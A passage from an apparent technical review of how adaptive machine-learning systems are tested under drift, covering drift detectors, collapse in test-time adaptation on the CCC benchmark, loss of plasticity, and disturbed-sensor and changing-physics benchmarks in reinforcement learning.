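In the weak regime, MMD with random Fourier features detected none of the drifted buckets. The sliced Wasserstein distance raised alarms in 9.5% to 16.7% of them, not much more often than in undrifted ones. Detection must therefore become possible when between 1.4% and 25.8% of the labels in a bucket are changed, but the study tested no percentages in between.

Much of the failure comes from how the score is calculated. Severity times scope is 0.45 in the strong regime and 0.025 in the weak one, so the weak drift is the same change at one eighteenth of the size. MMD with random Fourier features squares the differences it measures, so the weak drift adds 324 times less to the score. The threshold was also high, and bucket 25 largely determined it. Without that bucket, the average undrifted score would be only about a fiftieth of the threshold.

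Choi and Kim (2024) prove in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* that, with any fixed number of random features, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions that the test can barely tell apart, however large the samples. This is a reason to be cautious about using 200 features, but it is probably not what went wrong at Trendyol, because the test registered the same kind of change in the strong regime. The threshold and the natural differences between buckets are more likely causes. The weak drift raises the share of 1s by about 0.6 percentage points, while in bucket 25 that share was 2.8 points below normal without any drift.

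### An alarm without a recommender

The strong drift raises the share of 1s from 22% to 32%, and the tests use the label as well as the inputs. They could have detected the drift from the share of 1s alone, without detecting any change in how the label depends on the inputs. Pullu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose testing the inputs alone, the label alone, both together, and both with the labels shuffled. Using two rules that produce equal shares of 1s would have avoided it.

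The label is also less noisy than real clicks and purchases. Before the change, it follows exactly from one of the columns in the test, so real concept drift of the same size may be harder to detect. The experiment didn't include a recommender, use a frozen baseline or measure recovery time, so the results don't show whether Trendyol's recommendations would have become worse or how quickly the system would have adapted.

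In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) use injected drift to decide how a system should respond to an alarm. Their controller estimates the type of drift and chooses among seven actions, from doing nothing to retraining. To measure each action's effect, they generated 200 artificial episodes per dataset, each with a known type of drift. They tried every action soon after the change and compared the error 150 steps later with the error after doing nothing. Adapting the model to recent unlabelled inputs reduced error by 7 percentage points after covariate shift but only 3 after concept drift. Retraining reduced it by 8.5 points after covariate shift and 10.5 after concept drift, at twelve times the cost. They fixed these estimates of error reduction and cost before evaluating the controller.

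On a stream of tissue images from several hospitals, a baseline that raised alarms but never acted exceeded the 20% error limit on 46 steps and took 210 steps to recover. The controller reportedly never exceeded the limit and took 62 steps to recover. These figures conflict with the paper's definitions, under which recovery time is the number of steps until error is back within the limit. By that definition, the controller's recovery time should be zero, and the baseline should have exceeded the limit on at least 210 steps. The controller can also hand difficult cases to a person, and the error measure excludes those cases, so some of its advantage may come from answering fewer cases.

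## Long sequences of change: models that collapse or stop learning

Lamaakal and colleagues judged each response to drift by its effect 150 steps later. An adaptation that helps at that point can still do harm after 100,000 steps, because every update starts from the weights produced by earlier updates. Researchers have found two slow failures by running systems for that long. Image classifiers that adjust themselves without correct answers can become less accurate than they were with no adjustment. Networks that receive correct answers can gradually lose the ability to learn from them.

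### Adapting without correct answers

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained model during use with nothing but the inputs it receives. A camera on a car produces plenty of images in fog, but nobody labels them. Most methods therefore need a substitute for the correct answer, and a common one is the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each image a probability for every class, p₁ to pₖ. The entropy of these probabilities,

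H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ),

is highest when they are all equal and zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Tent, a method from 2021 on which many later ones build, adjusts the model after each batch of images so that the average entropy falls. It changes only a small set of weights, which scale and shift the signals inside the network.

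This works if the most probable class is usually the correct one. But if the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "cat" for an image of a blurred dog, the update pushes that probability towards 1 and makes "cat" more likely for the next blurred dog too. The update uses no labels that could correct the mistake. A model can also reach zero entropy, the lowest possible value, by assigning every image to the same class with complete certainty, which makes it useless as a classifier.

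In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) reproduced the failure in a very small model that separates two clouds of points on a plane. They rotated the points slightly and added noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that distinguishes the clouds. With moderate noise, minimising entropy brought the model to a good solution, where it stayed. With stronger noise, accuracy rose at first, but the updates then moved the model past the good solution to one with confident predictions and low accuracy. Early improvement on a stream is therefore poor evidence that adaptation is stable.

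### Keeping the difficulty constant

Most earlier tests of long-term adaptation used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs from 1,000 classes with 15 artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each at five severities. Testers joined the most severe version of each corruption into one stream of 750,000 images, called CIN-C. Press and colleagues objected that the stream is short and the corruptions change abruptly. They also noted that some corruptions are much harder than others, so a fall in accuracy may come from either a harder corruption or a failing model.

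Their replacement, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to every image, one after the other. Each has a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, so each pair has 441 combinations of severities. They measured how difficult each combination is by applying it to the same 5,000 photographs and recording the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with its weights fixed. With 210 ordered pairs of corruptions, this took 463 million corrupted images.

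The generator uses these measurements to choose a path from one corruption to the next. Each step either lowers the severity of the first corruption by 0.25 or raises that of the second by 0.25, until the first is gone. For example, snow might thicken as a zoom blur fades. The generator picks the path that keeps the fixed model's accuracy closest to a target, which is about 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. It then moves from the second corruption to a third in the same way.

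Testers can also set the speed to 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per step. An average transition on CCC-Medium has 34 steps, so at the middle speed it lasts about 68,000 images. Each run contains 7.5 million images, enough for about 110 such transitions and ten times as many as CIN-C. Combining the three speeds with three orderings of the corruptions gives nine runs at each level of difficulty. Since the underlying set has 50,000 photographs, each one appears about 150 times in a run, with different crops and corruptions.

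The calibration is strictly valid only for ResNet-50, because another network may handle blur better and noise worse. Press and colleagues report that the accuracy of unadapted vision transformers, a different family of image networks, was also stable on CCC. The calibration does not show whether any of these corruptions resemble natural changes in images.

### A failure that the shorter test missed

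Press and colleagues ran several adaptation methods on both streams. ETA refines Tent by skipping images with high-entropy predictions and images whose predictions resemble its average prediction so far. EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights at every step. Their own method, RDumb, is ETA but resets all the weights to their original values after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. All accuracies below are for ResNet-50.

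| Method | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Per-batch normalisation | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA more than doubled accuracy on CIN-C. On CCC-Medium at its middle speed, which is about as difficult and changes about as fast, ETA's accuracy fell to 1.1%, far below the frozen baseline. A developer who tested ETA only on CIN-C would have missed this collapse.

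Press and colleagues blame the shortness of CIN-C, but their figures suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. An accuracy of 1.1% over 7.5 million images is 82,500 correct answers. A model with 35% accuracy would reach that total within 236,000 images, less than a third of the length of CIN-C. If the 1.1% is an average over complete runs, ETA must have collapsed early on CCC, though it survived for longer on CIN-C. The constant difficulty of CCC may matter as much as its length, because CIN-C includes easier corruptions on which the model's predictions, and so its updates, are better.

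Per-batch normalisation avoids this problem because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next. It rescales the network's internal signals using the current batch's average and spread instead of those stored during training, so an odd batch can spoil only its own predictions. On CCC-Medium, its accuracy is 11 percentage points lower than RDumb's.

RDumb does well because ETA adapts quickly and degrades slowly. On corruptions set aside for tuning, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images (200 batches), then fell more slowly than it had risen. The interval between resets made little difference as long as it wasn't too short. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

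EATA's penalty prevented collapse on ResNet-50 but not on every network. On a vision transformer, EATA beat the frozen baseline on CIN-C (44.4% against 40.1%) but fell below it on CCC-Medium (38.5% against 42.0%), where RDumb reached 50.2%. Doubling the penalty reduced EATA's accuracy to 16.5%. RDumb also fell below the frozen baseline on CCC-Hard with another transformer, Swin (8.0% against 9.3%).

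The length of the test also affects tuning. For EATA on ResNet-50, a penalty one twentieth of the usual strength did best on a short stream of the tuning corruptions. It raised accuracy on CIN-C from 41.8% to 46.7%, slightly above RDumb, but cut accuracy on CCC-Hard from 8.7% to 3.8%. Tuning on a short stream can therefore select a penalty that is too weak for a long one.

### Deciding when to reset

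A reset discards useful adaptation along with the errors. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) measures this loss on CCC-Hard by comparing RDumb's accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset. About 60% of resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, but the other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points. After a reset that lowered accuracy, the model took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier peak, about a fifth of the time until the next reset. Resetting was still much better than not resetting, since ETA averaged 0.3% accuracy on CCC-Hard without resets and 9.8% with them.

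Lim and colleagues propose resetting only when the model shows signs of collapse. Their method, ASR, combines a batch's predictions into one average distribution over the classes, q₁ to qₖ, and computes its concentration:

C = q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₖ ln qₖ.

When a model predicts 1,000 classes equally often, C is about −6.9. It rises towards zero as the predictions concentrate in a few classes. ASR triggers a reset when C exceeds its running average, so it needs no labels. For ETA on CCC-Hard, C had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. The reset restores at least the half of the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and more layers when C is further above its average. A penalty then pulls weights that were important earlier back towards their accumulated values.

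On CCC-Hard, ETA reached 17.1% accuracy with ASR and 9.8% with fixed resets. ROID, a 2024 method that keeps mixing the original weights back into the model, reached 22.2% with ASR and 15.4% with fixed resets. Some of this advantage may come from tuning. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on 5% of a "holdout" run of CCC-Hard, but the speed and random seed they give for it match one of the nine runs in the benchmark. The same settings also worked well on other datasets, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

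The benefit of fixed resets also depends on when the data changes. In one set of CCC-Hard runs, they raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%. When Lim and colleagues made the duration of each corruption random, the same resets slightly lowered accuracy, from 16.5% to 16.0%. Fixed resets were also a disadvantage when earlier corruptions returned. On a stream that repeated the same four corruptions 20 times, ROID with fixed resets was 35.6% accurate on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. With ASR, its accuracy rose from 35.7% on the first pass to 43.0% on the last.

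Newer methods can still collapse. REM, published in 2025, raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 41.7% to 58.0% on CCC-Medium but averaged only 11.0% on CCC-Hard, below the frozen baseline's 14.8%. Its results on CCC-Hard varied so much between runs that some probably stayed above the baseline.

Lim and colleagues also reran the older methods, and the figures for collapse were hard to reproduce. RDumb's accuracy on CCC-Medium was almost unchanged, at 39.4% compared with 38.9% before. But ETA averaged 19.0% there instead of 1.1%, and EATA averaged 0.8% on CCC-Hard instead of 8.7%. EATA's penalty may explain its result. Press and colleagues had calculated the penalty from the first 2,000 images of the stream, because the official code used clean ImageNet photographs that a deployed model wouldn't have.

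ETA's new average of about 19% is above the frozen baseline of 16.9%, so by that measure it didn't collapse on CCC-Medium. But a model that was 39% accurate for half the run and failed completely for the rest would have roughly the same average. Because an average over a long stream can hide a collapse, the tester should also report accuracy over the last part of the stream.

### Why another study found no collapse

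*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, August 2026) reported no collapse for Tent, EATA or per-batch normalisation on a stream of 256 batches from CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's corruptions to small images from ten classes. The corruptions were at the highest severity and changed every 32 batches, with no resets. Two corruptions appeared twice, with 160 other batches in between. From the first appearance to the second, Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% on Gaussian noise and from 86.5% to 86.7% on motion blur.

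The stream was very short. Guha Majumdar and Saha don't state its batch size, but all the accuracies they report for the repeated corruptions are multiples of 1/2,048, which fits blocks of 32 batches with 64 images each. At that size, the stream's 256 batches would contain about 16,400 images, while a CCC run is over 450 times as long. On ImageNet-C, ETA needed about 200 batches to reach its best accuracy, so this test could easily have ended before any decline began. The paper limits its conclusion to streams of this length.

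But a longer stream might not have changed the result. Press and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images, 13 times the length of a CCC run, and it didn't collapse there either. The most likely reason is that the model is right more often on this dataset. At the highest severity, Tent's accuracy in Guha Majumdar and Saha's main experiment was 81%, so raising the model's confidence mostly reinforced correct answers. On CCC-Medium, the original model is right on fewer than one image in five. ETA's results on CCC fit this explanation, since ETA stayed above the frozen baseline on CCC-Easy but not on the two harder levels.

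Having few classes doesn't seem to protect the model. Lim and colleagues tested ETA on a stream with 109 classes that cycled 20 times through four styles of picture, such as paintings and sketches. Accuracy fell from 41.2% on the first pass to 34.2% on the last. They suspect that having fewer classes made the decline start sooner.

The finding for EATA is weaker evidence because EATA had almost stopped adapting on CIFAR-10-C, where its accuracy was within 0.09 points of per-batch normalisation on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to the filter that rejects uncertain images, but another of EATA's filters is a more likely cause. It rejects any image whose prediction has a similarity above 0.05 to the average of earlier predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, every prediction has a similarity of at least 0.32 (1/√10), so the filter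 rejects everything. With 1,000 classes, the minimum is 0.03 and the filter can work as intended. Press and colleagues used the 0.05 threshold for ImageNet.

Adaptation sometimes reduced accuracy even without a long decline. Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested each corruption and severity separately, and each method fell below the frozen baseline in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the original model was already at least 90% accurate. Tent lost 1.1 points on the mildest change in brightness. If any result below the frozen baseline counts as collapse, even per-batch normalisation can collapse, although its errors don't carry over to the next batch. To distinguish a constant loss from a growing one, the tester has to measure the gap from the baseline at several points along the stream.

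Batch size can matter as much as stream length. On one run of CCC-Easy, ROID's accuracy was about 50% with batches of 64 images but only 16.9% with batches of four. ASR raised accuracy with batches of four to 25.6%, still well below the frozen baseline's roughly 34%. A product that has to process each image as it arrives may not be able to use batches of 64.

Successive frames from a camera make the problem worse because they resemble one another. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, derive how far this similarity could shrink a batch. By their bound, B related images may be worth only B/C independent ones, where

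C = 1 + 4√ρ/(1 − √ρ)

and ρ, between 0 and 1, is higher when the dependence between images lasts longer. If ρ is 0.25, C is 5, and a batch of 64 frames may be worth only about 13 independent images. A test on shuffled photographs can therefore make a method look more stable than it would be on video.

Zhou and colleagues also define recovery time more strictly than the measures described earlier. A system recovers at the first step from which the probability that its excess error exceeds a set limit stays low permanently. A model that improves for 200 batches and then collapses hasn't recovered under this definition. But their guarantees assume that lowering the substitute objective also tends to lower the true error, and that the weights stay near their starting values. These assumptions probably fail when a model collapses, so the theory can't be used to predict when collapse will happen.

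### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Correct labels keep a model from training on its own mistakes, but they don't guarantee that it can keep learning. Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks. It differs from forgetting, which concerns old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity with labelled images and a simulated robot in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024).

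The image test, Continual ImageNet, pairs up ImageNet's 1,000 classes to make about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The network trained on one pair, was tested on new images of the same two classes, and then moved on to the next pair. Later tasks are no harder on average than earlier ones, so a fall in test accuracy means the network is learning less well.

The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it performed about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only draw a straight boundary between classes. Dohare and colleagues averaged their results over 30 runs and tried many learning rates, network designs and training algorithms. These choices affected when the decline started, but performance fell severely across a wide range of them. A test of ten tasks would have missed the decline and might even have shown an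 improvement, because well-tuned networks typically improved at first.

When tasks do become harder, the tester needs to compare the system with a new one trained from scratch on the same data. Dohare and colleagues did this in a second experiment, in which they gave a network five classes of images, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage they trained a new network on the same classes for comparison. Earlier training helped at first but became a handicap after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes the older network's accuracy was 5% lower than the new one's.

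The robot was a simulated four-legged "ant" that earned reward for moving forwards efficiently. It learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm for learning from rewards. The researchers changed the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million steps, so it had to adjust its walk each time. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with each change.

Dohare and colleagues also ran the ant for 50 million steps with constant friction. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant was failing in every attempt. So the changes in friction can't have been the only cause of the decline. The ant's own learning may also be a cause, because it changes the data the ant receives.

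The researchers found that many units in the failing networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. The remaining units had become less diverse, and the weights had grown steadily larger. Dormant units are hard to revive because a unit that is inactive on every input receives no learning signal.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a tiny share of the least-used units new random weights at every step. It kept the networks learning throughout the image tests. L2 regularisation, a simpler remedy that pulls all the weights slightly towards zero, maintained performance on Continual ImageNet for at least 5,000 tasks. Both remedies changed the network's internal state and improved its learning, which supports the proposed explanation. However, neither fully solved the problem for the ant. L2 regularisation kept the weights too small for the ant to settle on good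 behaviour, and continual backpropagation was very sensitive to its settings unless combined with some L2 regularisation.

Later research has connected the decline to the size of the updates. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes between networks that fail to fit their new training data and networks that fit them but do poorly on unseen examples. The paper reports that plasticity loss is milder if the effective learning rate, roughly the size of an update relative to the weights, doesn't fall too far. Raising that rate again can restore much of the lost ability. Each update becomes relatively smaller as the weights grow, which may be one reason keeping them small helps.

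### Abrupt tasks and gradual change

Few real systems face thousands of unrelated tasks with a sudden switch between each. Change can be more gradual, as when a word such as "sick" gains a new meaning and people keep using the old one too. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether gradual change does the same damage as sudden switches. They used two image tests and two text tests, varying only how abruptly one task replaced the next.

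One of the image tests gives every picture a random label and replaces all the labels at each new task. To make the change gradual, Liu and Mou first faded the old labels into equal probabilities for all classes, and then faded in the new ones. With ten classes, a quarter of the way through the transition, a picture's old label has a probability of 55% and each of the others has 5%. The other image test scrambles the pixels in a new order for each task, so Liu and Mou blended the old and new versions of each picture, gradually increasing the share of the new one. For tasks where old and new examples can't be paired like this, they mixed the two sets and gradually increased the share of new examples.

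Networks lost much less plasticity when tasks changed gradually, and the loss of plasticity was closely related to how abruptly the tasks changed. Liu and Mou explain this using the idea of a basin, a region of possible weights with a good solution at the bottom. If the task changes slightly, the basin moves slightly, and ordinary training can follow it. After a sudden change, the weights may lie in the basin of a poor solution. Their proof assumes that the basin is smooth and bowl-shaped, and that training gets close to the bottom before the next small change. Few practitioners could check either condition in a large network.

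Halfway through the fading, all classes have equal probabilities, so the labels contain no information. Training on them pushes the network's predictions back towards uniformity, which might undo some of the damage separately from any effect of making the change gradual. Mixing old and new examples avoids this and is closer to how a word changes its meaning. Liu and Mou also suggest using their blending methods as a remedy for abrupt changes, but developers can do this only if they have data from both tasks and can delay the full switch.

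Their result suggests that Continual ImageNet, with its sudden changes of task, may exaggerate how quickly a network would lose plasticity in use. Adaptive systems can still fail when change is gradual or absent. ETA collapsed under the smooth changes of CCC-Medium, though it survived the abrupt ones of CIN-C, and the ant lost its ability to walk even though the floor never changed.

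## Distorted sensors and altered physics in control tasks

Dohare and colleagues changed the friction under their simulated ant, but its sensors kept working perfectly. A real robot's sensors can also drift or fail, and its motors can weaken. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test suite that causes such faults on purpose. It contains more than 60 simulated tasks, most of them for robots, and the tester chooses which part of the agent loop to disturb.

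### Where a disturbance enters

Robust-Gymnasium can alter the state or reward that the agent observes, the agent's action before it reaches the environment, or the environment itself. In the earlier heating example, the faulty thermometer alters the observed state and the open window alters the environment. A false reward affects only an agent that still uses rewards to adapt.

A disturbance can be random, or an adversary can choose it to do as much harm as possible. Changes to the environment may affect the robot's body, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5, or its surroundings, as when a second robot arm gets in the way. The tester also sets how often the disturbance occurs. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, an ant trained with PPO lost more reward when noise entered its observations every 50 steps than every 100.

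### Noise, offsets and stuck sensors

A simple heating controller with a target of 20 °C shows why the type of sensor fault matters. The controller averages its last 100 readings, then turns the boiler up slightly if the average is below 20 °C and down slightly if it is above. The room therefore settles at the temperature at which the average reading is 20 °C.

Suppose each reading has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 2 °C. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of 2/√n °C, or 0.2 °C for 100 readings, so the room stays close to 20 °C. If every reading is instead 2 °C too high, so is the average, however many readings it includes, and the room settles at 18 °C.

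| Fault | Reading when the room is at T | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean noise | T plus a random error | Stays close to 20 °C |
| Constant offset | T + 2 | Settles at 18 °C |
| Gain error | 1.1 × T | Settles at 18.2 °C |
| Delay | The temperature ten minutes ago | Overshoots and may swing around 20 °C |
| Stuck sensor | Always 19 | Boiler rises to its maximum |

A gain error looks almost the same as an offset at this target. At a target of 10 °C, however, the gain error leaves the room only 0.9 °C too cold, while the offset still leaves it 2 °C too cold, so testing at two targets can tell them apart. A delay does no harm while the temperature is steady, but in a room that warms by 0.2 °C a minute, a ten-minute delay makes the reading 2 °C too low. Averaging lengthens the delay, because the average of 100 readings taken a minute apart is about 50 minutes behind.

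The faults also differ in how fully an adaptive system can correct for them. No amount of learning makes a single noisy reading exact, but an offset destroys no information, so an agent can recover completely by learning to treat a reading of 22 as 20. It can discover the offset only if its reward depends on the true temperature. If the comfort score comes from the same faulty thermometer, the agent gets the full score when the room is at 18 °C, because the thermometer reads 20. The true state is available in a simulator, so the tester has to decide whether the reward should use it.

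Robust-Gymnasium's standard formula adds normally distributed noise with an adjustable mean to the state. A nonzero mean adds a constant offset, which is observation skew. Uniform noise can include an offset too. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues compared an adversarial attack with random noise between 0.2 and 0.8. That noise has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so most of the disturbance was a constant offset.

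The adversary in that experiment was a language model that received the ant's current state and reward and returned a false state. It reduced PPO's reward more than the uniform noise did. The example code instructs the language model to keep its changes within a range but doesn't check their size, so larger changes may have caused some of the extra drop in reward.

### Training with noise or meeting it later

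Gu and colleagues tested PPO and another common learning algorithm, SAC, on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for moving forwards. They added zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to its observations or its actions. The noise was present during both training and testing in the "in-training" condition, and only during testing in the "post-training" condition. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, and most in the post-training condition.

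The agent trained with noise resembles an oracle baseline, and the agent that encounters noise only after training resembles a frozen one, so the difference in their performance shows how much adaptation could gain. Measuring how much an adaptive system actually gains, and how quickly, requires introducing noise partway through learning.

Training with noise can also improve an agent. Gu and colleagues found that PCRPO, an algorithm that balances reward against safety limits, did better on a walking task when noise disturbed its actions or its observed safety cost than it did without noise. An oracle trained this way may therefore have an advantage beyond knowing the new conditions.

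The severity is also hard to interpret. HalfCheetah's observations include joint angles in radians as well as speeds. If the noise applies to the raw values, 0.1 is an error of almost 6 degrees in a joint angle but can be trivial relative to the speed of a fast-moving joint. And because the noise has a mean of zero, the experiment doesn't test the effect of a miscalibrated sensor.

### Delays and failing sensors

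*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Real-World RL Suite, which can delay observations, actions and rewards. The team trained two leading algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 attempts on each of four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. The delay was present throughout training, so the results also show how well an agent can learn the distorted task, and give little evidence about recovery from a sudden fault.

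Performance fell as the delays grew. Delayed observations did about as much harm as delayed actions, and delayed rewards did less. On most tasks, performance didn't drop significantly until rewards were delayed by around 100 steps, although the humanoid's performance fell sooner. A late reward can still reinforce the action that earned it, but an agent that receives observations late has to act without knowing its current position.

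Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also gave the agents extra inputs containing only random numbers. On three of the four tasks, the agents learned to ignore them and still reached their best performance, though sometimes more slowly. The amount of noise in the observations is therefore a poor measure of severity unless the tester knows which inputs the policy uses.

The suite's combined benchmark includes stuck sensors, dropped sensors (which stop delivering readings) and other difficulties. Both algorithms failed quickly on it, even when each difficulty was mild. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues treat a sensor's condition as part of the state that the agent can't observe, and suggest giving agents a memory. A single reading of 19 °C could come from a working thermometer or a stuck one, but if the reading is still 19 °C after an hour of full heating, the thermometer is almost certainly stuck.

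### Changing the physics on a schedule

A pump that gradually loses efficiency presents the opposite problem, because its sensors can be accurate while the effect of each action changes. To imitate such changes, Robust-Gymnasium includes an ant task in which gravity follows a wave:

gravity = 14.715 + 4.905 × sin(0.5i).

Gravity varies between its value on Earth, 9.81, and twice that. Wind strength varies in the same way. OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, did much worse on this task than in constant, undisturbed conditions.

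That comparison combines two effects, since gravity on the changing task varies and is also 50% stronger on average. The suite has another setting with gravity fixed at 14.715, which would make a better comparison. The speed of the change is also unclear. The formula labels i as an episode, meaning one attempt at the task, but the text defines it as a training step. Gravity completes a full cycle in about 13 units of i, so a cycle takes either about 13 training steps or about 13 attempts, with gravity changing between attempts.

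*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this kind of ambiguity by separating when a parameter changes from how it changes. A scheduler determines at each step whether the parameter changes, and an update function sets the new value. In the paper's example, the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. One scheduler and update function add 0.1 to the pole's mass at every step, and another pair randomly raises or lowers gravity at every third step.

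This separation lets a tester vary the speed of a change without altering its total size. The pole's mass could rise from 0.1 to 1.1 in one jump or in ten steps of 0.1. If an agent recovers from the slow change but not the sudden one, the speed must be the reason, provided the tester compares the two runs after the mass has reached 1.1.

NS-Gym also controls what the agent learns about each change. The tester can give it no notification at all or choose from three kinds:

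- A basic notification says which parameter has changed.
- A detailed notification also gives the size of the change.
- A full environment model is a copy of the task in which the agent can try out plans. With detailed notifications, the copy matches the current conditions. Otherwise it still has the original ones.

None of these reveals future changes. The agent also plans and trains entirely in a fixed environment, and encounters the changing one only when it acts.

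### A lake that becomes more slippery

Keplinger and colleagues illustrate these levels with Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in its chosen direction with probability p and otherwise slips to either side with equal probability. In the tests with a single change, p starts at 0.7 and changes after the agent's first move.

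Suppose the shortest route includes three moves, each with a hole on one side. At p = 0.7, the chance of slipping into the hole is 15% per move, so the agent has a 61% chance (0.85³) of surviving all three. If p falls to 0.4, the chance of slipping into the hole doubles to 30% per move, and the chance of surviving all three falls to 34%.

The agent may have a safer way past. If there is a wall opposite the hole, the agent can steer into the wall. It then stays where it is or slips forwards or backwards, but can't slip into the hole. This takes longer, but works however slippery the ice is.

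If the agent isn't told about the change, it can only infer it from how often it slips. In ten moves, it would slip three times on average under the old conditions and six under the new ones. It would slip six or more times in about 5% of ten-move runs even if nothing had changed, and it may fall into a hole before it has made ten moves.

From a basic notification, the agent learns that the ice has changed, but not whether it is more or less slippery. Even a detailed notification may not include this, because for probabilities NS-Gym reports only the distance between the old and new distributions, not the direction of the change. A fall in p from 0.7 to 0.4 gives the same distance as a rise from 0.7 to 1. The agent needs the up-to-date model to learn that p is now 0.4 and that the short route has become dangerous.

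### Six algorithms with and without notification

Keplinger and colleagues compared six algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) simulates many possible futures before each move, and AlphaZero uses a trained network to guide this kind of search. PA-MCTS combines MCTS with a network trained under the old conditions. RATS plans for the worst change its assumptions allow. ADA-MCTS learns the new conditions as it acts and avoids risk until it has learned them. DDQN acts without planning, using a network trained in advance.

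The table shows the share of attempts that reached the goal on the lake and the average score on the cart, which corresponds to the number of steps the pole stayed up. The pole's mass rose by 0.1 at every step. "Told" means that the planning algorithms received an up-to-date model and that DDQN had 0.4 seconds to retrain. PA-MCTS combines search and old knowledge in an adjustable mix, and its figures here are for a setting of 0.25.

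| Algorithm | Lake, p = 0.4: not told | Told | Lake, p = 0.6: not told | Told | Cart: not told | Told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 149 | 703 |
| AlphaZero | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 251 | 204 |
| PA-MCTS | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 109 | 1,392 |
| DDQN | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 96 | 101 |
| RATS | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.86 | – | – |
| ADA-MCTS | 0.67 | – | 0.56 | – | – | – |

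Keplinger and colleagues conclude that notifications generally help, but the results on the lake are mixed. For most algorithms, notifications make too little difference to matter, especially as the stated standard errors vary widely. DDQN did worse with notifications, probably because 0.4 seconds of retraining was enough to disrupt its old policy but not to learn a better one.

RATS did equally well on the lake whether or not it was told p, perhaps because a cautious route such as steering into the wall is safe at any p. Caution didn't make up for the missing information on a task in which the agent has to cross a slippery bridge. On a scale where −1 is a fall and 1 is success, RATS scored 0.34 when told that p had fallen to 0.4, but −0.98 when not told.

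Notification made the greatest difference on the cart, where PA-MCTS scored almost 13 times as high with it as without it. A deployed controller would not receive the pole's new mass after every step. It would have to detect the change and estimate the new mass from the pole's movements. A score with notification leaves out detection delays, missed changes, false alarms and estimation errors, so it overstates how well the whole system adapts. Even a short delay would matter on the cart, because the mass doubles after the first step and is 11 times its original value after ten. The score with notification is more useful as an oracle baseline. To test the complete system, the tester can connect a real detector and notify the agent only when the detector raises an alarm.

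Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, used NS-Gym without notifications. In three of their six environments, the physics changed at random moments, for example when a car's engine lost power. Agents of the kind they studied store estimates of how much reward each action will bring, and these go out of date in situations the agent no longer visits. Their method picks situations at random and moves the stored estimates slightly towards a neutral value:

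new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × neutral value.

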